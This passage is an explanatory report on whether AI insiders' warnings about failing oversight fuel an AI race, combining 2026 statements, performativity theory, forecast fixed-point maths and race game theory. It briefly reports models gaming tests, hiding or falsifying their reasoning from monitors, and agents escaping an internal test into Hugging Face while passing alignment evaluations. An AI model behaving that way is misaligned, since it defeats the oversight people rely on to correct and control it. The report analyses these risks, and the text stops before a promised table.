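# Whether insider predictions that AI oversight will fail become self-fulfilling

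## What AI insiders have said about racing and oversight

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (through Google DeepMind) and Meta, and they have Chinese competitors. For several years, current and former employees of the American companies have warned publicly that they may not be able to control what they are building, and that competition pushes them to build it faster than they think wise. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) had counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements of this sort since 2023. One was a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

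Such warnings may help cause the outcome they describe. Executives who hear a rival's staff say that nobody can slow down might conclude that slowing down is pointless. The same words might instead persuade companies and governments to agree on limits. The effect depends partly on exactly what the insiders have said, which the press has often reported imprecisely.

"Insider" here means a current or former employee or executive of a company that builds the most capable AI models. "Oversight" means the checks people keep on AI development: a company's own safeguards, outside evaluators, laws and international agreements. In early September 2026, the United States had little oversight from outside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI creators race to understand their creations* that no federal agency or outside body had a required role in checking the most advanced systems,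 and that the companies decided when to report worrying behavior.

An AI race is a contest in which developers, or countries, speed up because they expect the others to. A company that slows down alone to spend six more months testing a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor, and if the competitor keeps going, someone builds the dangerous model anyway. The sums at stake are very large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI one at more than $1 trillion. Some staff may also have a motive other than money, because they think of their own company as the careful one and believe that falling behind would give the lead to someone careless.

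### Four kinds of statement

What insiders say about all this falls into four kinds, which call for different responses from a listener:

- A fatalist claim: competition will defeat oversight whatever anyone does.
- A conditional warning: oversight will fail unless someone takes a named step.
- A probability forecast: a number, or a rough likelihood, for an outcome such as human extinction or a takeover by AI systems.
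- A race justification: we cannot stop because they will not.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made several of these statements in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on September 6, 2026, three days after the company released a model called GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He judged that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

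That warning is conditional, because Pachocki went on to name the steps. He wanted companies' voluntary safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until such shared bars exist, he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also called on governments to make international coordination a top priority.

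Pachocki wrote in the same essay that OpenAI focuses its research on self-improving AI because he and his colleagues believe it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that he did not think greatly accelerating this research was the right collective choice, especially in the short term. So a senior executive holds that the whole field should probably go slower, but that his own company should keep pursuing the research that speeds it up. These positions are consistent if he expects other companies to continue regardless, so what each company believes about the others matters a great deal.

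Pachocki said the strongest argument he could see for speed was that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI that others build or misuse. This argument is also a claim about what other people will do. He warned against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness".

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. His [resignation thread on X] drew more than 115 million views within days, and parts of it sound fatalistic.

 

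Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. But he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination", and thought pacing agreements between American laboratories had become more viable. He did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and said that doing so might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He wants his former colleagues to give up fatalism, and closed the thread by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

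He repeated the condition when he testified to the New York City Council on October 5. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) quoted him as saying that loss of control was more likely than not "on the current path".

Forecasts are harder to classify because a probability alone doesn't show what would change it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread by agreeing that AI developers "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. His reply did not mention rivals. His estimate is roughly in line with older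 opinion. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from humans losing control of advanced AI.

Paul Christiano states the conditions on which his forecasts depend. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On November 9, 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by declaring a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development and that the true risk was therefore lower, but he thought it would remain exceptionally high even then.

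A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), he put the one-year figure nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them down. He was speaking as a private citizen. Both estimates are alarming, but the risk he describes depends on how fast developers go, which is something people choose.

Christiano also argued that weak security at the leading companies could make it hard for them to slow down later. An adversary could steal their models or methods, then race ahead if a company slowed because its systems were going wrong, putting that company under severe pressure not to slow. He therefore wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms immediately until they fixed their security, which he thought would take months, perhaps a year. He admitted that few people share this view.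 But his position was not fatalistic, since *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he believed a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

The public mostly hears the race justification secondhand, from people explaining why their colleagues carry on. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers who believe AI could cause human extinction continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Government officials make the same kind of argument about countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, said that the Chinese would not pause.

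This justification comes closest to fatalism because it treats the rival's conduct as fixed. But it is a weaker claim, because saying that stopping alone would achieve nothing doesn't rule out that stopping together would achieve a good deal.

### Doubts about control and doubts about rivals

Much of the apparent despair about oversight has little to do with competition. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Their reasons were technical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also makes the model better at cheating on them. Developers had also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most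 advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

Pachocki had described the second problem in September, saying OpenAI's own evaluations indicated that the company was progressively less able to rely on this kind of monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related point in testimony to the New York City Council about OpenAI agents that had broken out of an internal test in July and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the agents had earned reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

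The insiders Mills interviewed disagreed about what to do. Some thought the control problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, which makes sense only if they thought stopping was possible. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, a concern directly about their own employers and only indirectly about rivals. The companies disputed this. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

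Only doubt about whether rivals will cooperate is a claim about competition, and the difference matters for whether a statement can make itself true. Whether a particular model hides its reasoning does not depend on what anyone believes about a competitor. Whether a competitor will hold back may depend on exactly that. (Pessimism about control could still have some effect of its own, for example by drawing researchers toward the problem or driving them away from it.)

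In practice the two doubts appear together, because each makes the other worse. A race would be much less dangerous if control were easy. Since control is hard, safety work needs time, which a racing company thinks it lacks. Coxon linked the two in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), saying that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He was describing a fear about the future, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

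### How rare outright fatalism is

Pachocki, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Christiano, Kokotajlo, Dean Ball and Alex Turner all made public statements that drew press attention between September and November 2026. None of these eight insiders said that competition will defeat oversight no matter what anyone does.

Four of the eight attached a condition to their warnings. Pachocki and Coxon explicitly asked for coordination, and Christiano asked for a pause and government action to slow development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who wrote that a real loss of control is entirely possible "if we do not act". The other four neither promised that coordination would work nor ruled it out. Hubinger gave a probability, as did Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who told the New York council that the chance of an AI takeover was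 roughly one in three. Kokotajlo described technical weaknesses and a careless industry culture, and Marks described motives.

The companies have also taken the conditional position. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic wanted all the leading laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all pleading for strict limits on the same day.

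These eight people are a small, non-random sample. People who think the race is unstoppable have little reason to resign loudly or address a city council, so public statements probably undercount fatalists. David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave some evidence of private fatalism when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that company chiefs are desperate for something to defuse the race but generally "don't believe that's possible", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He is an outsider inferring what others believe, so his testimony deserves modest weight. Pessimism about the race also need not extend to oversight. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, conceded that slowing the race may be impossible but proposed a route to oversight that does not need the industry's permission.

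Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor incumbents. The accusation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. It is harder to dismiss for executives. But an insincere warning can change a rival's expectations as effectively as a sincere one if the rival believes it.

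The audience may also hear something more hopeless than the speaker said. Wells's account of the Toronto lectures ran under the subtitle "AI will probably kill most of us", attributed to a top AI researcher. In the text itself, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if AI development goes at full speed, and lower if governments intervene. A rival executive or a minister who reads no further than the subtitle sees a nearly fatalist claim that nobody made.

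One hypothesis is that such statements weaken cooperation. People at each company and in each government hear that the others will not stop, so they expect no restraint and put their money and effort into speed. Coxon offered a little support for this from inside Anthropic, where he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help to justify pushing ahead. A rival hypothesis is that the statements prompt cooperation, because each company learns that people at the others are also frightened and might accept limits, and governments gain a reason to impose them.

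Both hypotheses could be true of different statements, with justifications for racing contributing to the first process and conditional warnings to the second. It is difficult to separate either effect from what would have happened anyway, because the warnings of 2026 coincided with real incidents. Coxon credited the attack on Hugging Face with making agreements between American laboratories more viable.

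## How a prediction can cause or prevent what it predicts

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believed it and acted on it. Merton (1948) named the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented bank. In 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumor spreads that it is not, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. Banks lend out most of what people deposit, so this one cannot repay everyone at once. As the queue grows, other depositors have more reason to join it, and the bank fails within two days.

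Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and provokes behavior that makes it true. Afterward the error is hard to see, because whoever spread a rumor that a bank was insolvent can point to the ruined bank as proof. Merton thought the same process could help start a war. If two governments believe that war between them is "inevitable", each answers the other's moves with measures it considers defensive, and both build up stockpiles that make war more likely. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior so much that it does not come true.

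Merton also had evidence from a real case, in which white trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. He replied that exclusion had left those workers with few other jobs, and that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted them. The unions that admitted Black workers may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it does show what happened where people stopped acting on the belief, and most claims about self-fulfilling predictions lack such evidence.

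### Theories that change markets

Performativity is a broader idea: the capacity of a statement, theory or model to change the thing it describes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed it by studying finance. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, sets out the distinctions MacKenzie drew:

- Generic performativity: people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use a piece of economics.
- Effective performativity: their use of it has some effect on the economy.
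- Barnesian performativity (after the sociologist Barry Barnes): their use of it makes the economy more like the theory's description.
- Counterperformativity: their use of it makes the economy less like the description.

Suppose an AI insider says that no company will ever slow down. The statement is generically performative if a minister's staff put it in a briefing, and effectively performative if the briefing changes a decision. The prediction becomes more likely to come true if the minister then drops a plan for joint limits, and less likely if the minister is alarmed and pushes the limits through.

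*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Barnesian performativity among the later names for Merton's idea. But the two differ because Merton's prophecy has to be false at first, whereas a theory that changes a market may also describe it correctly, as Mäki points out.

MacKenzie's main example is option pricing. An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price by a certain date, and the Black–Scholes–Merton model gives a formula for what that right is worth. (The Merton in the name is the sociologist's son.) In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the history of the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it had discovered price patterns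 that already existed. The traders bought options that looked cheap by the formula and sold those that looked expensive, and trades of that kind push prices toward the formula's values.

According to Mäki, MacKenzie credited the model's wide adoption partly to the authority of economics, the model's simplicity and its public availability. A short, quotable claim by a senior AI researcher has the same advantages.

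In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford reserve that term for cases in which using a model undermines the model's assumptions. A model that merely fits badly, which is common in finance, does not qualify. For example, a trading rule might assume that a fund can always sell shares near the current price. If hundreds of funds adopt the rule and sell at the same moment, the price collapses, and the assumption fails because they all relied on it.

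Critics have objected that a theory may spread because it is accurate. *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, argued that true theories naturally affect the world, but only as far as they actually explain or improve it. The post also called counterperformativity "ad hoc" because, if a theory counts as performative when the world comes to match it and counterperformative when it doesn't, no result could count against the idea. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, worried that the test for performativity might be too easy to pass, since markets consist of what people do and every economic idea in use is in some trivial sense "performed". MacKenzie himself calls the opposite extreme, that any arbitrary formula could have succeeded if people with enough authority had proposed it, a "crude claim".

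If traders on the Chicago exchange had adopted the formula only because it was already right, prices there should have matched it from the start, and MacKenzie and Millo say they did not. Even so, only the arbitrage is clearly an effect of the theory. Markets may have moved closer to its assumptions for other reasons as well. Research on teachers' expectations of their pupils has run into the same difficulty. Expectations match results mainly because teachers judge their pupils accurately, and the self-fulfilling effect is usually modest.

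The same caution applies to AI. Insiders who predict that rivals won't stop may be right about what those rivals would do anyway. If the race then continues, we can't tell from the prediction's accuracy whether it helped keep the race going.

### When a public forecast can still be correct

If announcing a forecast changes the outcome, it isn't obvious that any announced forecast can be right. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied this problem for market prices, and Herbert Simon studied it the same year for election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates their result. Let P be the public prediction and R(P) the value that results after people react to it. The prediction is correct if R(P) = P, and a value of P that satisfies this is called a fixed point. A fixed point always exists if R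 is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and the quantities involved stay within bounds.

When the forecast is a probability, a graph shows why. The response curve plots the actual probability on the vertical axis against the announced probability on the horizontal axis, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve cannot start below the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is below 0, and it cannot end above the diagonal at the right edge, because none exceeds 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, which means at least one forecast would be correct when announced.

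Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may not be able to find it. As Palacio-Vera notes, they would have to know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and each degree of belief has its own fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the problem to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

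Philosophers have attacked Simon's proof too, as in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation* (1982). One objection in this debate is that the theorem requires continuous quantities, while the number of voters is always a whole number. This hardly matters for a large electorate, but it could matter more for AI, where a handful of boards and governments make the decisions and one change of mind could shift the outcome abruptly.

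### A worked example

Let f be the probability of oversight failing that a trusted forecaster announces, and R(f) the actual probability after people have reacted. The simplest response function is a straight line:

R(f) = a + bf

Here a is the risk of failure if everyone thought failure impossible, and b measures how strongly belief affects the outcome. Pessimism makes failure more likely if b is positive, perhaps because companies give up on restraint, and less likely if b is negative, perhaps because frightened governments act. The numbers below are invented, since nobody has measured this function for AI.

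Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, so that announcing a forecast f makes the actual risk 0.2 + 0.5f. The forecast equals the actual risk at the fixed point, f = 0.4, so a forecaster who announces 0.4 will be right. A forecaster who announces 0.9 raises the actual risk to 0.65, which is still well below the forecast. A gloomy forecast can therefore worsen the outcome without fulfilling itself.

If a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, the fixed point is 0.6, and announcing 0.9 lowers the actual risk to 0.45. Critics might later call the forecaster an alarmist, even though the forecast helped lower the risk. In this case a reassuring forecast is harmful, because the risk is 0.9 if everyone believes a forecast of 0.

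| Announced risk | Actual risk if pessimism feeds failure (0.2 + 0.5f) | Actual risk if pessimism prompts action (0.9 − 0.5f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The amount the announcement contributed to the 0.65 risk depends on what people believed before they heard it. If they put the risk at 0.4, the actual risk would have stayed at 0.4 without the announcement, so the forecaster added 0.25. If they put it at 0.8, the actual risk was already 0.6, and the forecaster added only 0.05. People may also believe a forecaster only in part. If an audience that believes the risk is 0.4 hears a forecast of 0.9 and moves halfway towards it, the audience ends up believing 0.65, and the actual risk is then 0.525.

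AI executives have heard for years that their rivals won't stop. That belief could be doing a lot of harm even if any one new statement of it adds almost none.

Forecasters who care about accuracy will not necessarily settle on the fixed point. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and success as 0, so lower scores are better. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.1f. Announcing the correct 0.4 therefore scores 0.24, but announcing 0 scores 0.20. If a is 0.3 instead, a forecaster gets the best score by announcing certain failure. The reason, according to a commenter on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, is that a forecaster improves their score both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

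### Repeated forecasts and two stable outcomes

Forecasters can usually revise their predictions, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens when they do, in machine-learning terms. In one of its examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank later retrains its model on the results. A model is performatively stable if it is the best possible model for the data that come from using it, so that retraining would return the same model. The stable forecast in the worked example is the fixed point.

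Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- Strong convexity: the penalty for error curves upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so that there is one clear best model.
- Joint smoothness: the slope of that penalty changes no faster than a rate β as the model or the data change.
- Limited sensitivity: changing the model by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times that amount, and ε is smaller than γ/β.

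With squared error and a single probability, γ equals β and ε is the absolute value of b. The test then requires b to lie between −1 and 1, which means that a change in the forecast changes the actual risk by a smaller amount. Both lines above pass. If a forecaster starts at 0.9 and each time announces the risk that resulted from the previous forecast, the first line gives 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625 and so on, falling toward 0.4. The second gives 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.6 from alternate sides.

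If any one of these conditions is missing, the process can fail to converge. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will alternate between 0% and 100% forever. A government would produce something like this if it restrained AI companies whenever the official forecast of disaster reached 50% and eased the restraints as soon as the forecast fell.

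*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that even when the conditions hold, retraining reaches the stable point only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. The theorem also assumes that the same forecast always gets the same response. Audiences for AI warnings learn, and may stop listening to a warning they have heard many times, so I would use the result only as a rough guide to which feedback settles down.

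A straight line normally has only one fixed point. An S-shaped response can have three. This shape arises when mild pessimism changes few decisions, moderate pessimism changes many, and deep pessimism finds few left to change. One such function is

R(f) = 0.1 + 0.8(3f² − 2f³)

which crosses the diagonal at about 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The middle crossing is unstable. There the curve has a slope of 1.2, so a small departure grows: a forecast of 0.6 produces an actual risk of 0.62, a forecast of 0.62 produces 0.64, and the risk climbs to 0.85. A forecast of 0.4 sets off the same movement in reverse, down to 0.15. At the two outer points the slope is 0.6, so small departures die away.

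Here a pessimist who announces 0.85 and an optimist who announces 0.15 would each be right if people believed them. A statement that pushes belief across 0.5 can also permanently change the outcome, while one that moves belief from 0.15 to 0.3 has only a temporary effect. Merton's bank works this way because depositors leave their money in as long as they expect others to.

Whether expectations fulfill themselves depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like someone who protects a shared resource only when others seem likely to neglect it. In his model, expectations fulfill themselves when all or nearly all of the group are trackers. A public forecast that everyone believes can then come true even if no private forecast could have been correct. With a significant share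 of hermits, the forecaster has to understand the underlying situation, because credibility alone won't make the forecast come true. AI companies could be either, depending on how confident each would need to be that a rival will hold back before it does so itself.

### Four conditions

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances such as "I promise", in which saying the words is itself the act. Mäki argues that economic theories, by contrast, can only cause changes in the economy indirectly, when people learn about a theory, change their beliefs and perhaps their motives, and then behave differently. Likewise, a prediction that AI oversight will fail can only help cause that failure by changing how people behave.

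For a prediction to have fulfilled itself, then, four things must be true:

1. The outcome was open beforehand. Merton's bank could have survived, and a run could also destroy it.
2. The audience believed the claim, or at least believed it more than before.
3. The belief changed what people did.
4. What they did produced the outcome.

For a self-defeating prediction the last condition changes: what people did prevented the outcome.

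The straight-line example shows why all four matter. The effect of an announcement is the change in belief, multiplied by the change in conduct per unit of belief, multiplied by the change in risk per unit of conduct. The product of the last two is b. If any of these is zero, so is the effect. If the outcome was already certain, no conduct could have altered the risk.

Merton required that the prediction be false at first. This report instead requires that the outcome be undecided when the prediction is made, because Merton's requirement suits a rumor that a solvent bank is insolvent better than a forecast of 50%, which a single outcome can neither confirm nor refute.

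An analyst can easily establish one condition and assume the rest. Coxon's resignation thread was very widely viewed, but that doesn't show how many readers believed it or whether any executive acted differently. A change in conduct is probably the hardest condition to establish, because companies rarely reveal what they would have done otherwise.

### Whether talk of an AI race helps create one

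Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, brought this kind of concern to AI early. They warned that the narrative of a race carries risks, as an actual race does, including incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), from a Washington think tank, likewise argued that the narrative of an AI arms race creates new risks. Others have since made the stronger claim that race talk brings the race about. Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, called the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism", as reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes the feedback in most detail. Put together, the argument has five premises:

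1. American companies and officials describe AI as a contest whose winner gains lasting dominance.
2. The description overstates what China is doing.
3. Leaders in both countries come to believe it.
4. Each country speeds up and avoids limits because it expects the other to do so.
5. Each treats the other's acceleration as proof that the description was right, and the race becomes real.

People do talk this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most tasks). He said OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such talk can also weaken oversight at home without affecting China. Lawfare quotes a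 technology lobbyist and a trade organization's leader who invoked the race with China while arguing against state regulation of AI.

The evidence that the description is exaggerated is more mixed. Transformer points out that China's main AI blueprint doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. (The article's author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article doesn't independently confirm the earlier argument.) But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months in 2026. China may therefore be a close competitor even if it has no state crash program for AGI.

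Werner's most useful point is that China also hears the warnings American companies aim at Washington. If Chinese leaders believe that whoever falls behind will be permanently subjugated, they have reason to catch up or to stop whoever is ahead, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that the race framing is "not merely rhetorical" and is changing how policymakers in both countries understand the relationship. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the US government's new AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes how declaring a race can make oversight harder to achieve.

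The link from belief to action is weaker. Werner cites China's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund announced in May 2024. But China adopted both after the United States had restricted its access to advanced chips, and those restrictions would have hurt Chinese companies whatever anyone had said about a race. The fund was also China's third round of state-led chip investment in a decade. Race talk may have helped produce the American restrictions, but in that case China was reacting to the policy, and its reaction is poor evidence that the talk persuaded anyone in Beijing.

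Many people think such talk merely reflects incentives that would exist anyway. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says there is clearly competition, even if it is hard to measure. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first to build AGI would gain so much that each side has reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. Two governments could reach that conclusion without hearing it from Silicon Valley. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted part of this, writing that race rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", such as competition among companies for a limited pool of researchers.

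Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, answer by assuming, as the case for racing does, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that a race would then raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy, so the assumptions that seem to justify racing make it self-defeating. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out and provoke it to attack. I find these arguments persuasive about what leaders should do, but they don't show that leaders see it that way, and governments may follow an incentive that is bad for them.

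I think the answer depends on the two parts of an incentive to race, which are what each side stands to gain and what it expects the other side to do. Talk may barely change the money or military advantage at stake, but it can change what each side expects. If a company would race whatever its rivals did, b is close to zero and the talk is only a description. If it would hold back when confident that its rivals would too, talk that destroys this confidence removes a reason for restraint, even if everything said about money and power is accurate.

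Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons in the second way. Bauschard quotes him as warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He also argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. How cautious he thinks democracies can be therefore depends on how close behind he believes China is.

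## When beliefs about rivals change the choice to race

Suppose two AI companies must each choose between racing and restraint, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Let p be the probability that one company assigns to its rival showing restraint. A company that keeps hearing that nobody will slow down may lower its p. Whether a lower p changes its choice depends on its payoffs, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The table gives illustrative payoffs for three standard games.

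| Outcome for the company | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the assurance game (also known as a stag hunt), a company that holds back gets 4 if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A company that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races. If the company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so the company's belief threshold is p = 2/3. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the company switches to racing, because it now expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the company keeps racing.

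The prisoner's dilemma differs in a single payoff: a company that races alone gets 5, more than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. The expected payoff is then 2 + 3p from racing and 4p from restraint, so racing is better by at least 1 whatever the company believes about its rival. Both companies race and get 2 each, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Talk that changes a company's beliefs about its rival therefore doesn't change its choice.

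Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The worst outcome is that neither swerves. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, the expected payoff is 1 + 3p for restraint and 5p for racing, so restraint is at least as good when p ≤ 1/2. A company that is pessimistic about its rival therefore gives way to avoid a disaster. But the rival is still racing, so oversight may fail anyway.

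In the assurance game, a rival's racing makes a company's own racing more attractive, so economists would call racing a strategic complement. In chicken, it makes the company's own racing less attractive, so they would call racing a strategic substitute. Racing is also a complement in the prisoner's dilemma, but the effect is never large enough to change the company's choice. If a company's racing makes oversight more likely to fail, the slope b of the response function is zero in the prisoner's dilemma, while around the threshold it is positive in the assurance game and negative in chicken.

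The threshold in an assurance game is what a company loses by holding back when its rival races, divided by the sum of that loss and what the company gains by holding back when its rival does too. Here the loss is 2 and the gain is 1, so the threshold is 2/3. The stag hunt in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, so its threshold is 1/2.

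### Races that nobody can leave

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that later work on AI races usually starts from. Every team in it builds AI, and chooses only how careful to be:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
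3. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The enmity e runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

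Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety.

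If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams choose low safety because they have little other hope of winning. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a leader with a very small lead takes almost no precautions. Choosing less safety would add needless risk, and choosing more would give the runner-up reason to lower its own safety and overtake.

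Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

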